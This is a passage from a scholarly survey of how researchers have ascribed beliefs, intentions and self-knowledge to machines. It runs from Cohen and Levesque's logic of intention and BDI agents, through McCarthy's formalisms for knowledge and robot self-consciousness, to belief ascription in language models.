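In words, x wants p to become true and believes that it is not true yet. x can give up this goal only after coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be. A robot with the persistent goal that there be coffee on Anna's desk may stop when it believes the coffee is there, or when it believes that the building has run out of coffee for good. It may not stop merely because it has noticed something more interesting. Cohen and Levesque also allowed an agent to hold a goal relative to a reason. If the robot is fetching the coffee because Anna asked for it, it may also stop when it no longer believes that she wants any.

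An intention to perform an action a is a persistent goal of a particular kind:

`(INTEND x a) ≡ (P-GOAL x (DONE x (BEL x (HAPPENS a))?; a))`

The question mark indicates a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The test excludes accidents. A robot that intends to switch off an alarm, but does so by backing into the switch without noticing, has not carried out its intention. Cohen and Levesque gave a similar but longer definition for intending that a proposition be true.

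The theory must also handle side effects. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that this will hurt, does not thereby intend to be in pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every future she has chosen contains the pain, so the pain satisfies the definition of `GOAL`. But she is not committed to it. If she learned of a painless method, she would drop the pain from her plans without believing that she had already suffered it or never would. She would also drop it if she learned that nobody could fill the tooth, even if she still believed that fillings hurt. The pain is therefore not a persistent goal, so she does not intend it.

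Cohen and Levesque acknowledged that this solution has limits. If two propositions are logically equivalent, or if the agent believes at all times that the two always go together, a persistent goal for one is also a persistent goal for the other. A patient committed to having a filling would also count as committed to being in pain if she was permanently convinced that she would be in pain exactly when she was having the filling.

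### Singh's counterexamples

In 1992 Munindar Singh found unwelcome consequences of Cohen and Levesque's theory, one of which concerns a theorem about when persistent goals come true. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose that an agent has a persistent goal p, is never wrong when it believes p, and never comes to believe that p is impossible before dropping the goal. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and by the definition of a persistent goal it must first believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. The second is excluded, so the agent will come to believe p, and since it is never wrong when it believes p, p will be true.

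Singh's example was the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh had this goal, was always right about whether Kohl was there, and never believed that Kohl would fail to get there, it would follow that Kohl reaches the summit, even if neither man did anything about it. The mistake is to assume that agents always drop their goals eventually, while the definition allows them to do so only when they believe the goal has been achieved or never will be. People also drop goals for other reasons, such as being tired of waiting.

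Singh's other objections concern intentions to act. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal is not yet true, so an agent that has just rung an alarm cannot intend to ring it again. The definition also requires the agent to know, before it acts, the whole sequence of actions that will fulfil its intention. A robot that intends both to deliver a parcel and to recharge its battery fails this requirement if it does not yet know the order of its steps.

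Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper with the same title as Creel's thesis, proposed repairs to the original theory. In their version, an agent intends an action for the sake of an expected outcome, which can differ each time. Somebody who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot at that moment, and a lumberjack wants each blow to cut deeper than the last. They also distinguished weak intentions, which don't require a complete plan, from strong ones, which require the agent to believe that it is now carrying out a plan that will succeed. An agent can hold several weak intentions and fit their steps together as it goes along. To deal with the case of the chancellor, they also assumed that an agent does not put off acting on its commitments forever. These repairs keep most of the original theory, but an agent must now have some idea of what its actions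 cause, which the logic itself does not describe.

An agent can satisfy the definition of a persistent goal without storing a description of it. Creel observes that an agent need not be aware of the clause about when it may drop its goal, and so may misunderstand its own commitments. Cohen and Levesque offered their theory as a specification for designers rather than as a logic in which agents should reason about themselves. It is a very exact way of ascribing intentions to an agent from the outside, but engineers also used it to build systems. Milind Tambe's STEAM, which coordinates teams of programs, draws on a theory of joint intentions that grew out of Cohen and Levesque's.

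### Belief-desire-intention agents

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, instead of defining it in terms of the other two. In their logic, each world that an agent believes possible is a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to it. A goal picks out some of these branches as desirable, and an intention picks out some of the desirable ones as those the agent will try to follow. The agent controls which action it attempts, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds. In their example of a thief, robbing a bank, trying to rob it and failing, and never trying have quite different consequences, so a theory of action has to represent all three.

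Rao and Georgeff treated the dentist example differently from Cohen and Levesque. They required every world that the agent believes possible to have a corresponding goal world, but did not require every goal world to have a corresponding belief world. The patient's goals can therefore include a world in which the filling does not hurt, although she believes that it always will. Pain is then not true in all her goal worlds, so it is not even a goal. However, some of her goal worlds are ones she considers impossible, which Cohen and Levesque had ruled out. Some unrealistic features of possible-worlds logics also remain. For instance, the agent intends every logical truth and everything that follows logically from its intentions.

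Because intention is a separate attitude, designers can choose how long an agent should keep its intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also give up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may give up when success is no longer one of its goals. Suppose a robot intends to deliver a parcel to room 12 and the recipient cancels the order. An open-minded robot may drop the goal and with it the intention, while a single-minded robot must carry on as long as it believes it can get there.

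A blindly committed agent must also adjust its beliefs to fit its intention in order to stay consistent. In this logic, an agent that intends an outcome must have it as a goal, and must therefore believe that it is possible. So a blindly committed robot that has not yet delivered its parcel can never come to believe that room 12 is permanently sealed, whatever it sees.

Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, and will actually succeed if its beliefs are true. They recognised that this result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, a weakness similar to the one Singh objected to. So they proved another theorem for single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs while acting. This theorem comes closer to explaining why intentions lead to success, but it applies fully only to agents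 whose beliefs about the future are true, a condition Rao and Georgeff admitted is hard for real agents to meet.

One of their axioms is that if an agent intends something, it believes that it intends it. As with the stone and the sensor under Halpern and Moses's definition, the logic gives the agent this belief without requiring it to look inward. How a robot could observe its own intentions is a separate problem. The approach nevertheless proved practical. Creel reports that the Procedural Reasoning System, a program of this type built by Georgeff and Amy Lansky, was first used to detect faults on NASA's Space Shuttle. In such a program, beliefs, goals and intentions are data structures it uses to choose its next step, so the designer has decided in advance which parts of the machine to describe in mental terms.

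### Shoham and the light switch

Yoav Shoham went further and made mental terms part of a programming language. In agent-oriented programming, which he set out in full in 1993, the programmer writes rules about what an agent believes, what it can do and what it has committed itself to. A typical rule has the agent commit itself to an action when another agent requests it, if its own beliefs meet certain conditions. Agents inform each other of facts and ask each other to do things, and the interpreter updates their beliefs and carries out their commitments when the time comes.

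Shoham did not think that anything in a machine forces people to call it an agent. His example was a light switch, which one can consistently describe as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current and does so whenever it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham saw no purpose in this description, because we understand the switch well enough to have a simpler mechanical account. His reasoning applies McCarthy's distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions to the kind of device that Searle had used to argue against McCarthy.

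A programming language makes the ascription more definite, since the programmer can look up which sentences the agent has stored as beliefs. McDermott's warning about suggestive names still applies, because a built-in keyword for belief does not show that the sentences are beliefs. The way the interpreter uses the sentences does support calling them beliefs, for example when it makes a commitment depend on them.

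### Can an outsider check?

When one team wrote all the agents in a system, it could decide for itself what "believes" meant. But in the 1990s, engineers wanted programs from different companies to negotiate and exchange information, which required a common language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry body founded in 1996, published a standard that defined messages by the sender's mental states, in a logic related to Cohen and Levesque's. Under this standard, an agent may send an "inform" message with the content p only if it believes p, intends the receiver to come to believe p, and does not already believe that the receiver has an opinion about p.

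Singh and Michael Wooldridge both objected in 1998 that no outsider could check whether a program complied with the standard. Suppose that a seller's program informs a buyer's program that only three seats are left. Under the standard, the message is proper if the seller's program believes this. The buyer sees only the message, so if there turn out to be forty seats, the buyer cannot tell whether the program was mistaken, in which case it complied, or lied. Even an inspector with access to the code would need a rule for deciding which states of the program count as believing that three seats are left, and the standard provided none. The underlying problem, which Wooldridge had described and Creel also mentions, is that nothing in a program's architecture corresponds to the possible worlds in these logics.

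McCarthy had looked for such a rule in his belief predicate, but his criteria were deliberately vague. The criterion of sincere assertion makes an exception for lying, so an inspector could apply it only if he already knew what the buyer wanted to find out. Two inspectors could also choose different predicates, and a standard that companies must obey cannot leave that choice to the inspector.

Wooldridge considered defining the mental terms by the states of the program, as Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge does. If a standard required the seller's program to *know* that three seats are left, an inspector could list the possible states of the whole system and check whether three seats are left in every state in which the program would send that message. Compliance would then be a mathematical property of the program. But the inspector needs the code, and the check may take too long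 for a large program. The requirement is also stricter than the original one. A program cannot know something false, so an honest program with an out-of-date list of seats would violate it.

Singh proposed that the standard define messages by the public commitments they create instead of by mental states. When the seller's program informs the buyer that three seats are left, it commits itself to the buyer that this is true. When it accepts an offer, it commits itself to delivering the ticket. Anyone with a record of the messages can list these commitments and, once the facts are known, check which ones the program kept. This works without access to the code and is close to how people enforce contracts, where a seller who promised a ticket owes one whatever he privately intended. But Singh's approach cannot distinguish a program that lied about the seats from one that made a mistake.

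## Explicit sentences about a robot's own knowledge, goals and ignorance, 1977–2015

A buyer who gets a wrong answer about the number of free seats would like to know what the seller's program believed. The program could also use facts about its own beliefs. If it could represent that its list of seats was a day old, or that it had no information about a certain flight, it could look for better information before answering. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* observes that the machines built so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs, but that programs will need them to reason about what they don't know and where to find it out.

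MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, shows what can go wrong without such beliefs. It advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, asking about symptoms, laboratory tests and suspected bacteria before recommending antibiotics. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) reported that it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial diseases. It could also explain its reasoning. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

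MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It therefore couldn't represent that the patient's diarrhoea also needed treatment, or that this treatment was outside its competence. When a user named a bacterium missing from its database, it replied "unrecognized response" but inferred nothing from this failure. McCarthy thought an advanced version might need knowledge about other people's knowledge, so that it could infer from a doctor's specialty, such as tropical medicine, that he would know how to treat cholera.

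Some experts told him MYCIN would be usable if somebody kept its database up to date. Others said it was not even close, because it didn't know its own limitations. He found the case unclear because the doctor using the program could supply the common sense it lacked, which nobody could do for a robot working alone.

### Introspection and four levels of self-consciousness

According to McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a machine introspects when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state. A program does this in a simple way when it checks whether it has certain information and asks for it if not. McCarthy also mentioned operating systems that compute a checksum of themselves every few minutes to verify that no malfunction has changed them.

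McCarthy thought introspection should in principle be easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect the entire memory that holds its instructions and data. In this sense, a program can have privileged access to its own state, unlike an observer who sees only its outputs. But it also has to interpret what it reads. He admitted that the programs of 1979 did little interesting introspection, because programmers did not yet know how to make a program examine itself usefully.

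Even a program with full access to its own memory cannot always predict its own behavior in time. With enough free storage, it can work out how it would react to an input by simulating itself. But if it could always finish the simulation before acting, it could then do something else and make the prediction false. McCarthy concluded only that self-simulation is necessarily slow. A program can still know general facts about itself, such as that it never sells seats on a full flight.

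McCarthy expected self-consciousness to come in many kinds, and described four levels. At the most primitive level, a machine can almost always observe or control certain facts about itself, such as the positions of its joints. At the second level, its language has a term "I" for an object whose location can change, like that of other objects. He did not want to require a body in one place, since a distributed computer might have scattered sensors and motors. At the third level, "I" is one actor among others and can do things under conditions similar to theirs. The fourth level requires predicates such as "believes", "wants" and "can" that apply to "I", beliefs about past situations, and the ability to imagine future ones.

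The Advice Taker of 1959 would have reached the second level, because it stored where "I" was, but not the fourth, because its notation for wants could not specify who wanted something.

### Knowing a telephone number

At the fourth level, a robot needs a language for stating what it and others know. *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (McCarthy 2000), an annotated version of a 1979 paper, sets out a notation that McCarthy first sketched in 1977. The notation deals with a difficulty that the logician Gottlob Frege discussed in 1892. Suppose Mike and Mary have the same telephone number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, he also dialled Mary's. But if Pat knows Mike's number, he does not necessarily know Mary's, because he may not know that they share a telephone.

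Ordinary logic allows anyone to replace a term with another that stands for the same thing, which is right for dialling and wrong for knowing. Earlier logicians had dealt with this by modifying the logic. McCarthy kept ordinary first-order logic and added concepts to the objects it can talk about. In his notation, `mike` is the man and `Mike` is the concept of him. The function `telephone` takes a person to a number, while `Telephone` takes the concept of a person to the concept of that person's number. The facts about Pat are then consistent:

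```
know(pat, Telephone(Mike))
¬know(pat, Telephone(Mary))
telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)
```

Substitution would produce a contradiction only if `Telephone(Mike)` and `Telephone(Mary)` were the same concept, and they are not. Another function, `denot`, maps each concept to what it stands for, so `denot(Telephone(Mike))` is `telephone(mike)`.

The distinction matters for a robot that has Mike's number and a request to ring Mary. If its notation did not distinguish the number from the concept, the robot would conclude that it already knew Mary's number and would not look it up. To reach that conclusion correctly, it must also know that the two numbers are equal and have axioms about how knowledge combines.

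McCarthy distinguished knowing what something is from knowing that something is true. He wrote the first as `Know` and the second as `K`:

| English | Notation |
|---|---|
| Pat knows Mike's number | `Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike))` |
| Pat knows that Mike's number is 333-3333 | `K(Pat, Equal(Telephone(Mike), Concept1("333-3333")))` |
| Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number | `Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))` |
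| Joe knows that Pat knows Mike's number | `K(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))` |

`Concept1` gives a standard concept of a number, roughly its digits. Knowing whether a proposition is true is a case of knowing what, because it means knowing the proposition's value, which is true or false. If Pat does not know the number and Joe knows this, the third line of the table is true and the fourth is false. English uses different constructions for knowing a number and knowing whether something is so, but McCarthy saw "no reason to impose this infirmity on robots".

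Pat knows Mike's phone number if there is some standard constant that Pat knows to be equal to it. The constant must be standard. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, gave the example of an agent that knows only that Bill has the easiest phone number. The agent can name the number in a way, but cannot dial it. Digits are an obvious standard for numbers, but there is none for people, and McCarthy suspected that knowing a person would require new methods. He also declined to explain what a concept is, though he recognized that this might make some readers nervous.

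The notation can also keep an observer's words apart from those of the person he describes. In 1979 astronomers counted nine planets, and nine is composite (3 × 3). McCarthy wanted to state that Kepler did not know that the number of planets is composite, but did know that a certain number, which happens to be the number of planets, is composite. In the second statement, the phrase "the number of planets" is the observer's, and Kepler's knowledge concerns only the number nine. (Kepler counted six planets, and six is also composite, so he would have correctly called the number of planets composite, but on the basis of a wrong count.) An observer can mix his own terms with the subject's in this way, but a robot that stores sentences about its own knowledge can use only the terms it has.

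### The three wise men

A program that fails to find a number in memory can ask for it without storing any sentence about its ignorance, but in other problems ignorance is a premise. In *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge*, McCarthy (1978) treated a puzzle in which a king puts a white or black spot on the forehead of each of three wise men. Each man sees the other two spots but not his own. The king tells them that at least one spot is white, then asks them repeatedly whether they know the colour of their own spots. All three spots are white, and the men answer no the first two times and yes the third.

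With W for white and B for black, the king's announcement leaves seven possibilities: WWW, WWB, WBW, BWW, WBB, BWB and BBW. If it were WBB, the first man would see two black spots and know at once that his own was white. The same holds for the second man in BWB and the third in BBW, so when all answer no, everyone can rule out these three cases. If it were WWB, the first man would now know that his spot was white, because BWB has been ruled out. When all answer no again, they can rule out WWB and, by the same reasoning, WBW and BWW, which leaves only WWW.

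To express this, McCarthy used a relation `A(w1, w2, person, time)`, which means that if w1 is the actual world, then for all this person knows at this time, it might be w2 instead. A wise man knows his colour if it is the same in every world that is possible for him. He does not know it if there is a possible world in which it differs:

`∃w2 (A(w1, w2, S1, 0) ∧ color(S1, w2) ≠ color(S1, w1))`

Readers of the puzzle assume that the men have no other information, but the axioms have to state this. For each man and each colour that fits what he has seen and heard, they assert that there is a possible world in which his spot has that colour. Without this axiom, one of the men could have seen his own spot in a mirror, so nobody could prove that the first answer is no. When the men learn something, the axioms keep only those of their possible worlds in which it is true. A fictitious fourth man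 represents what the three know jointly, and because the axioms treat him as a person, McCarthy had to give him a spot too. A program at Stanford checked a proof that after two rounds the third wise man knows the colour of his spot.

In the second, harder puzzle, Mr. S knows only the sum of two numbers between 2 and 99, and Mr. P knows only their product. Mr. P says that he does not know the numbers. Mr. S replies that he knew that, and that he does not know them either. Mr. P then knows the numbers, and so does Mr. S. They are 4 and 13, which one can discover only by treating each admission of ignorance as information. Ma Xiwen of Peking University wrote a version of the axioms that separates the reasoning about knowledge from the arithmetic. McCarthy suspected that its axioms about learning were too strong and perhaps inconsistent, so he weakened them. He did not know whether Ma's proof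 would still work after the change.

In both puzzles, whoever wrote the axioms specified what each person does not know, but a robot has to work out for itself what it does not know.

### Consciousness as a part of memory

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) asked what a robot would need to know about its own mind to do the tasks people would give it. He used "consciousness of self" to mean that a program has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind, not that it has feelings. He wrote that if the philosophers who emphasise qualia, the felt qualities of experience, were right about them, it seemed robots would not need qualia to behave as humans do.

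In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, McCarthy (1995) described a robot whose consciousness is a part of its memory. The robot can reason only with sentences in that part. Its conclusions also go there, and push some older sentences out into the main memory. Some sentences about the surroundings appear in consciousness automatically, as when the robot notices who has come into the room, and others result from deliberate observation. The robot acts when it infers that it should, and some of its actions are mental, such as retrieving a sentence from the main memory.

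By July 2002, McCarthy had revised the paper to distinguish conscious information instead by whether the robot can observe it and, by observing it, gain further conscious knowledge about it. If a program reasons with a sentence but cannot form another sentence about it, the first sentence is conscious under the earlier account but not under the later one.

McCarthy listed the observations that a robot must be able to make. Applied to a delivery robot, they might produce sentences like these:

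| What the robot observes | A sentence it might store | A use for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Its body and power supply | "My battery is at 20 per cent" | Plan a recharge |
| Whether it knows something | "I do not know Anna's room number" | Ask somebody |
| A journal of past events, beliefs and actions | "At nine I believed that the lift was working" | Explain why it went to the lift |
| Its goals | "I have two parcels for the same floor" | Deliver them together |
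| Its intentions | "I intend to take the stairs" | Ignore the queue for the lift |
| How it reached its beliefs | "I believe Anna is in because her door is open" | Reconsider if the cleaner opened the door |
| Its whole mental state so far, as one object | "All my plans today assume that it is Tuesday" | Revise them together |

He added that the robot must know which goals it can achieve and what choices it has, which he identified with free will.

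Many programs already kept a list of goals and worked through it. McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, argued that the list must also be "observable and not merely obeyable". Colouring a map of the United States with four colours, so that no two neighbouring states match, illustrates the difference. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, observed that California has only three neighbours, so a colour will always be left for it and the program can postpone it to the end. With California off the map, Arizona has only three neighbours left and can wait too. The program can postpone every state in this way, then colour them all without undoing a choice. To discover this, it has to examine its list of states rather than simply work through it.

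The robot needs to observe where its beliefs came from because most of the important ones will come from nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. McCarthy had illustrated this in 1983 with a man who has a car. You conclude that you should ask him for a ride, drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired, and take it up again when you learn that it will be ready in half an hour. Programs called reason maintenance systems already recorded which beliefs depended on which, so that they could revise them. But according to *Todd Moody's Zombies*, they did not store these records as sentences they could reason with. McCarthy wanted a system that could answer both "Why do I believe p?" and "Why don't I believe p?"

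### Proving that one does not know

A robot can usually show easily that it knows a telephone number, by finding the number in memory or deducing it from other facts. Showing that it does not know the number is harder, because the robot has to show that no reasoning from its information would produce it. In the 1995 paper, McCarthy formalised this with Kurt Gödel's idea of relative consistency.

Suppose that the robot's theory of telephones consists of four axioms:

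```
1. telephone(anna) = 321-0142
2. telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)
3. Each person has exactly one telephone number, with seven digits.
4. Anna, Mike and Mary are three different people.
```

If the theory is consistent, it has a model, an imaginary world in which all four axioms are true. In one such world, Mike and Mary's number is 321-7758. If we change that number to 321-9000 and leave everything else alone, the first axiom is still true because it mentions only Anna, and the second is still true because Mike's and Mary's numbers have changed together. Everybody still has one seven-digit number, and there are still three people, so the altered world is also a model of the theory.

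Anything that follows from the axioms is true in every model. The axioms therefore don't imply that Mike's number is 321-7758, because that is false in the altered world. The same argument works for any other number, because one can always change it. So the robot's theory does not determine Mike's number, and the robot can store the sentence that it does not know the number.

The alteration has to keep all the axioms true. Changing Mike's number alone would make the second axiom false. If the robot also had the axiom that Mary's number is 321-7758, no alteration would work, which is correct because Mike's number would then follow from the axioms. The altered world serves the same purpose as the extra possible worlds in the puzzle of the wise men, but the robot constructs it from its own axioms, and nobody has to assert that it exists.

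The proof began with "if the theory is consistent", and the robot cannot drop this condition. An inconsistent theory implies every sentence, including every sentence of the form "Mike's number is ...", so if even one sentence does not follow from a theory, the theory is consistent. A robot that proved unconditionally that its beliefs do not imply a certain number would therefore also have proved its beliefs consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The robot could prove the four telephone axioms consistent by using its other knowledge to construct a model of them, but it could not do this for all its knowledge together, because it would have no other knowledge to use.

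Gödel had faced the same obstacle in 1940. He could not prove that set theory is consistent, but he proved that if it is, adding two disputed principles, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, does not make it inconsistent. According to McCarthy, the cases that matter most for AI do not require the complications of Gödel's proof. In practice, a robot would have to assume that its beliefs are consistent, as people do, and then look for the number.

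The method, like Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, ignores how hard a consequence is to find. It therefore could not show that a robot storing the product of two large primes does not know the primes. Someone also has to find the right alteration, which is simple for telephones but may not be for a large body of common-sense knowledge.

Other formal treatments of ignorance include autoepistemic logic. Konolige (1982), in *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, formalised the inference that an agent doesn't know something because it has only limited information and resources, and applied it to the wise men puzzle. Hector Levesque devised a logic with an operator for "all I know is ...". McCarthy (1997), in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, objected that a robot also needs to express "all I know about the value of x is ...". For example, at one stage of the second puzzle, all Mr. P knows about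 the two numbers is their product and that their sum is not the sum of two primes.

Penrose took Gödel's work as evidence that human minds can do what no program can. For any axioms of arithmetic that a robot uses, one can construct a sentence that is true if the axioms are sound but that the robot cannot prove from them. McCarthy replied that a program can carry out the same construction and apply it to its own previous axioms to get a stronger system. Repeating this step leads into very technical parts of logic, and he found it implausible that much about human thought depends on them. He also thought that Penrose used two kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denied to machines: reasoning about theories in general, and accepting assumptions nonmonotonically, for instance because they gave the simplest explanation. McCarthy wanted robots to have both abilities. He wanted them to be able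 to treat a whole mental state as an object, which would also let them reason about their own theories.

### Knowing what one would notice

Robots can also know how reliable their self-observation is. *Notes on Self-Awareness* contains two formulas about a machine's battery:

```
Knows(Machine, ∀s'(LowBattery(s') → Aware(LowBattery(s'))), s)
Knows(Machine, ¬∀s'(LowBattery(s') → Aware(LowBattery(s'))), s)
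```

In the first, the machine knows in situation s that it will be aware whenever its battery is low, so if it notices nothing, it can infer that the battery is not low. In the second, it knows that it will not necessarily be aware of a low battery, perhaps because a sensor is broken, so it should check in some other way or recharge at fixed times. McCarthy saw little use for sentences like "I am aware that I am aware", but expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be quite useful.

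Schubert described a similar inference by an imaginary household robot whose owner comes home and asks whether anybody has telephoned. The robot finds no record of a call, but this alone doesn't justify answering no, since it might have been out of earshot. It therefore reasons that it would hear a phone ringing nearby if it were conscious, and that it remembers such events for several days. Its records show that it was conscious and near the phone the whole time, so it concludes that nobody called. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the robot can check these premises for the false one, whereas a program that always treats "no record" as "no" has no such premises to check.

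### Programs that reported on themselves

In the abstract of the 1995 paper, McCarthy admitted that no programs yet had the kind of consciousness he described, although some had components of it. In the 2002 revision, he still wrote that no programs had "much introspective consciousness". Two years later, he expected self-awareness to be difficult to implement even in the most advanced logical formalisms. Operating systems could interrupt a running program at regular intervals to check on it, but he knew of only trivial applications of this. He wanted a theorem-proving program to observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas.

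The admission weakens the claim that robots *need* everything on his list. His reasons for each item were plausible, but they came from imagined cases and human introspection. Nobody could compare a robot that had these abilities with one that lacked them. MYCIN and the chess programs of the time performed well in their narrow domains with almost none of these abilities.

Researchers came closest to testing the design by building small parts of it. Schubert presented his proposals as variants and extensions of McCarthy's. His definition of explicit self-awareness required a broad model of the self, general abilities to reason and plan, and three further conditions. The system must store its self-knowledge in a form that is easy to examine, be able to display that knowledge, preferably in ordinary language, and reason about itself by the same methods it uses for everything else. A thermostat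 or an operating system may monitor itself without meeting the last condition.

Schubert also had a more practical account of "I don't know". His system answers questions with a procedure called ASK, which can make complex inferences but always stops after a limited amount of work. To find out whether it knows something, the system runs ASK. If the result is yes, it concludes that it knows, and if the result is no, that it doesn't. Asked whether 76543 is prime, such a system could truthfully say that it does not immediately know, calculate for a while, and then say that it now knows. This avoids the problem with Gödel's theorem, because "I don't know" means only that a particular procedure has not found the answer, not that the answer does not follow from the system's beliefs. *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, a 2007 paper from the same group, objects to the stricter meaning because,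 in general, no program can list all the propositions that a logical theory fails to prove.

Aaron Kaplan built a small demonstration with EPILOG, a reasoning program that Schubert's group had developed. When a user asked it what it was doing, it answered that it was conversing with him. When he asked what it knew about him, it answered that he was human, that the two of them were conversing, and that he had asked it what it was doing and what it knew about him. It denied being human, and when he asked whether it believed that it was not human, it said yes. It inferred all these answers instead of taking them from a script. However, the user had to type his questions as logical formulas, and most of the answers were formulas too. Schubert called the system "utterly bland and lifeless" because it only reacted to questions.

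One of EPILOG's answers was false. When the user asked what it could do, it replied that it could converse with humans and help them solve transportation problems. It could not solve transportation problems, but the researchers had given it a sentence saying that it could, to show that the program was able to use such information. By the definitions used so far, this sentence was explicit self-knowledge, because the program stored it and reasoned with it. But the program had not observed anything about its own abilities. A program's stored sentence about itself is no more reliable than the process that put it there, and this is also a problem with the self-reports of language models.

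In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues (2015) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gave robots a test in which they had to learn something about themselves. They took the test from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and described it as a much harder variant of the wise-man puzzle. The test uses five pills, three harmless and two that make whoever takes them unable to speak. Two robots each get a silencing pill, and a third gets a harmless one. A human tester then asks the robots which pill they received, and accepts an answer only with a proof.

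Instead of handing out pills, the researchers tapped three small humanoid robots on their heads, having muted two of them without the robots' knowledge. On hearing the question, each robot tried to prove that it had not received a silencing pill. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It heard itself and added a sentence to its knowledge:

`K(I, t4, happens(action(I*, S(I*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))`

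The robot's formula means "I know at time t4 that I myself said 'I don't know' at t4." The robot already had the axiom that anyone who takes a silencing pill cannot say anything afterwards. Since it had spoken, it could not have taken one. It tried the proof again, succeeded, and announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

The star in `I*` marks a first-person term, as distinct from a name or description of the same robot. Cogito, an earlier robot from the same laboratory, shows why the distinction matters. In a simulation of the mirror test, Cogito sees what it takes to be another agent with a red splotch on its head. When the agent twice makes the same movements as Cogito at the same time, Cogito infers that it is looking at its own reflection. It then concludes that it has a splotch itself, and wipes its forehead. Before that, it believed that the agent in the mirror had a splotch, but did not have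 the belief it would express as "I have a splotch".

Bringsjord does not believe that any of these robots are really self-conscious, because he thinks self-consciousness requires felt experience, which he holds a machine cannot have. The paper claims to reproduce only the logical structure of self-consciousness. Parts of that structure were also simplified in a simulation of the pill test that preceded the one with physical robots. The program gave the robot a sentence stating that it had spoken, rather than modelling how it recognises its own voice, and the experimenter had to type the question a second time to start the new proof.

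Measured against McCarthy's list, the robot that passed observed its own action and used the observation as a premise. It said "I don't know" because its attempt at a proof had failed, whereas McCarthy's method would require it to prove its ignorance. The second proof did not depend on that ignorance. The axiom about the pills covers every possible utterance, so the robot would also have passed if it had said "good morning". The wise men, however, needed to know what the others did not know in order to solve their puzzle.

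## Ascribing beliefs to language models, 2020–2026

A researcher could find out what EPILOG or the robot in the pill test believed by printing its stored sentences. A language model has no such list. It is a large network of numbers, called weights, that takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model makes "Louisiana" likely and "banana" unlikely. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers obtain the weights by training the network to predict a vast body of human writing, then adjust them so that the model gives more of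 the answers people rate highly. Nobody enters the sentence "New Orleans is in Louisiana", but the finished model can answer questions and plan trips that depend on that fact.

McCarthy's belief predicate `B(s, p)` requires a state s, and a language model has several candidates for it. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her name is Anna and asks it to play a medieval astronomer. If s is the weights, which are the same in every conversation, an observer may ascribe the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, but no belief about Anna. If s is the weights plus the conversation so far, the chatbot also believes that the user is called Anna, until the conversation ends. The astronomer it is playing believes that the Sun goes round the Earth.

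McCarthy had already allowed for two subjects in one body when he compared the Chinese room to Jekyll and Hyde. A language model can play any number of characters and switch between them mid-conversation.

### Characters, robots and memory files

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that chatbots are best understood as playing parts. Before the user's first message, the model receives text, hidden from the user, that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, for example as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model continues this text in a way its training makes likely, so it produces what such an assistant would say. Its training data also contains novels, screenplays and science fiction, so a user can lead it to play a rejected lover or a computer that turns on its makers.

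Unlike an actor, who usually studies one part in advance, a language model does not settle on a single character. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

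McCarthy's rule for single beliefs works well here. Suppose the answers so far fit both a fox and a badger. Under one good predicate, the machine believes that the object is a fox, and under another, that it is a badger. The rule counts only beliefs that all the good predicates include, so the machine believes that the object is an animal but has no belief about which one. As Shanahan and colleagues pointed out, a chatbot could also write down an object in notes hidden from the user. Anyone who could read them would then have a reason to prefer one predicate.

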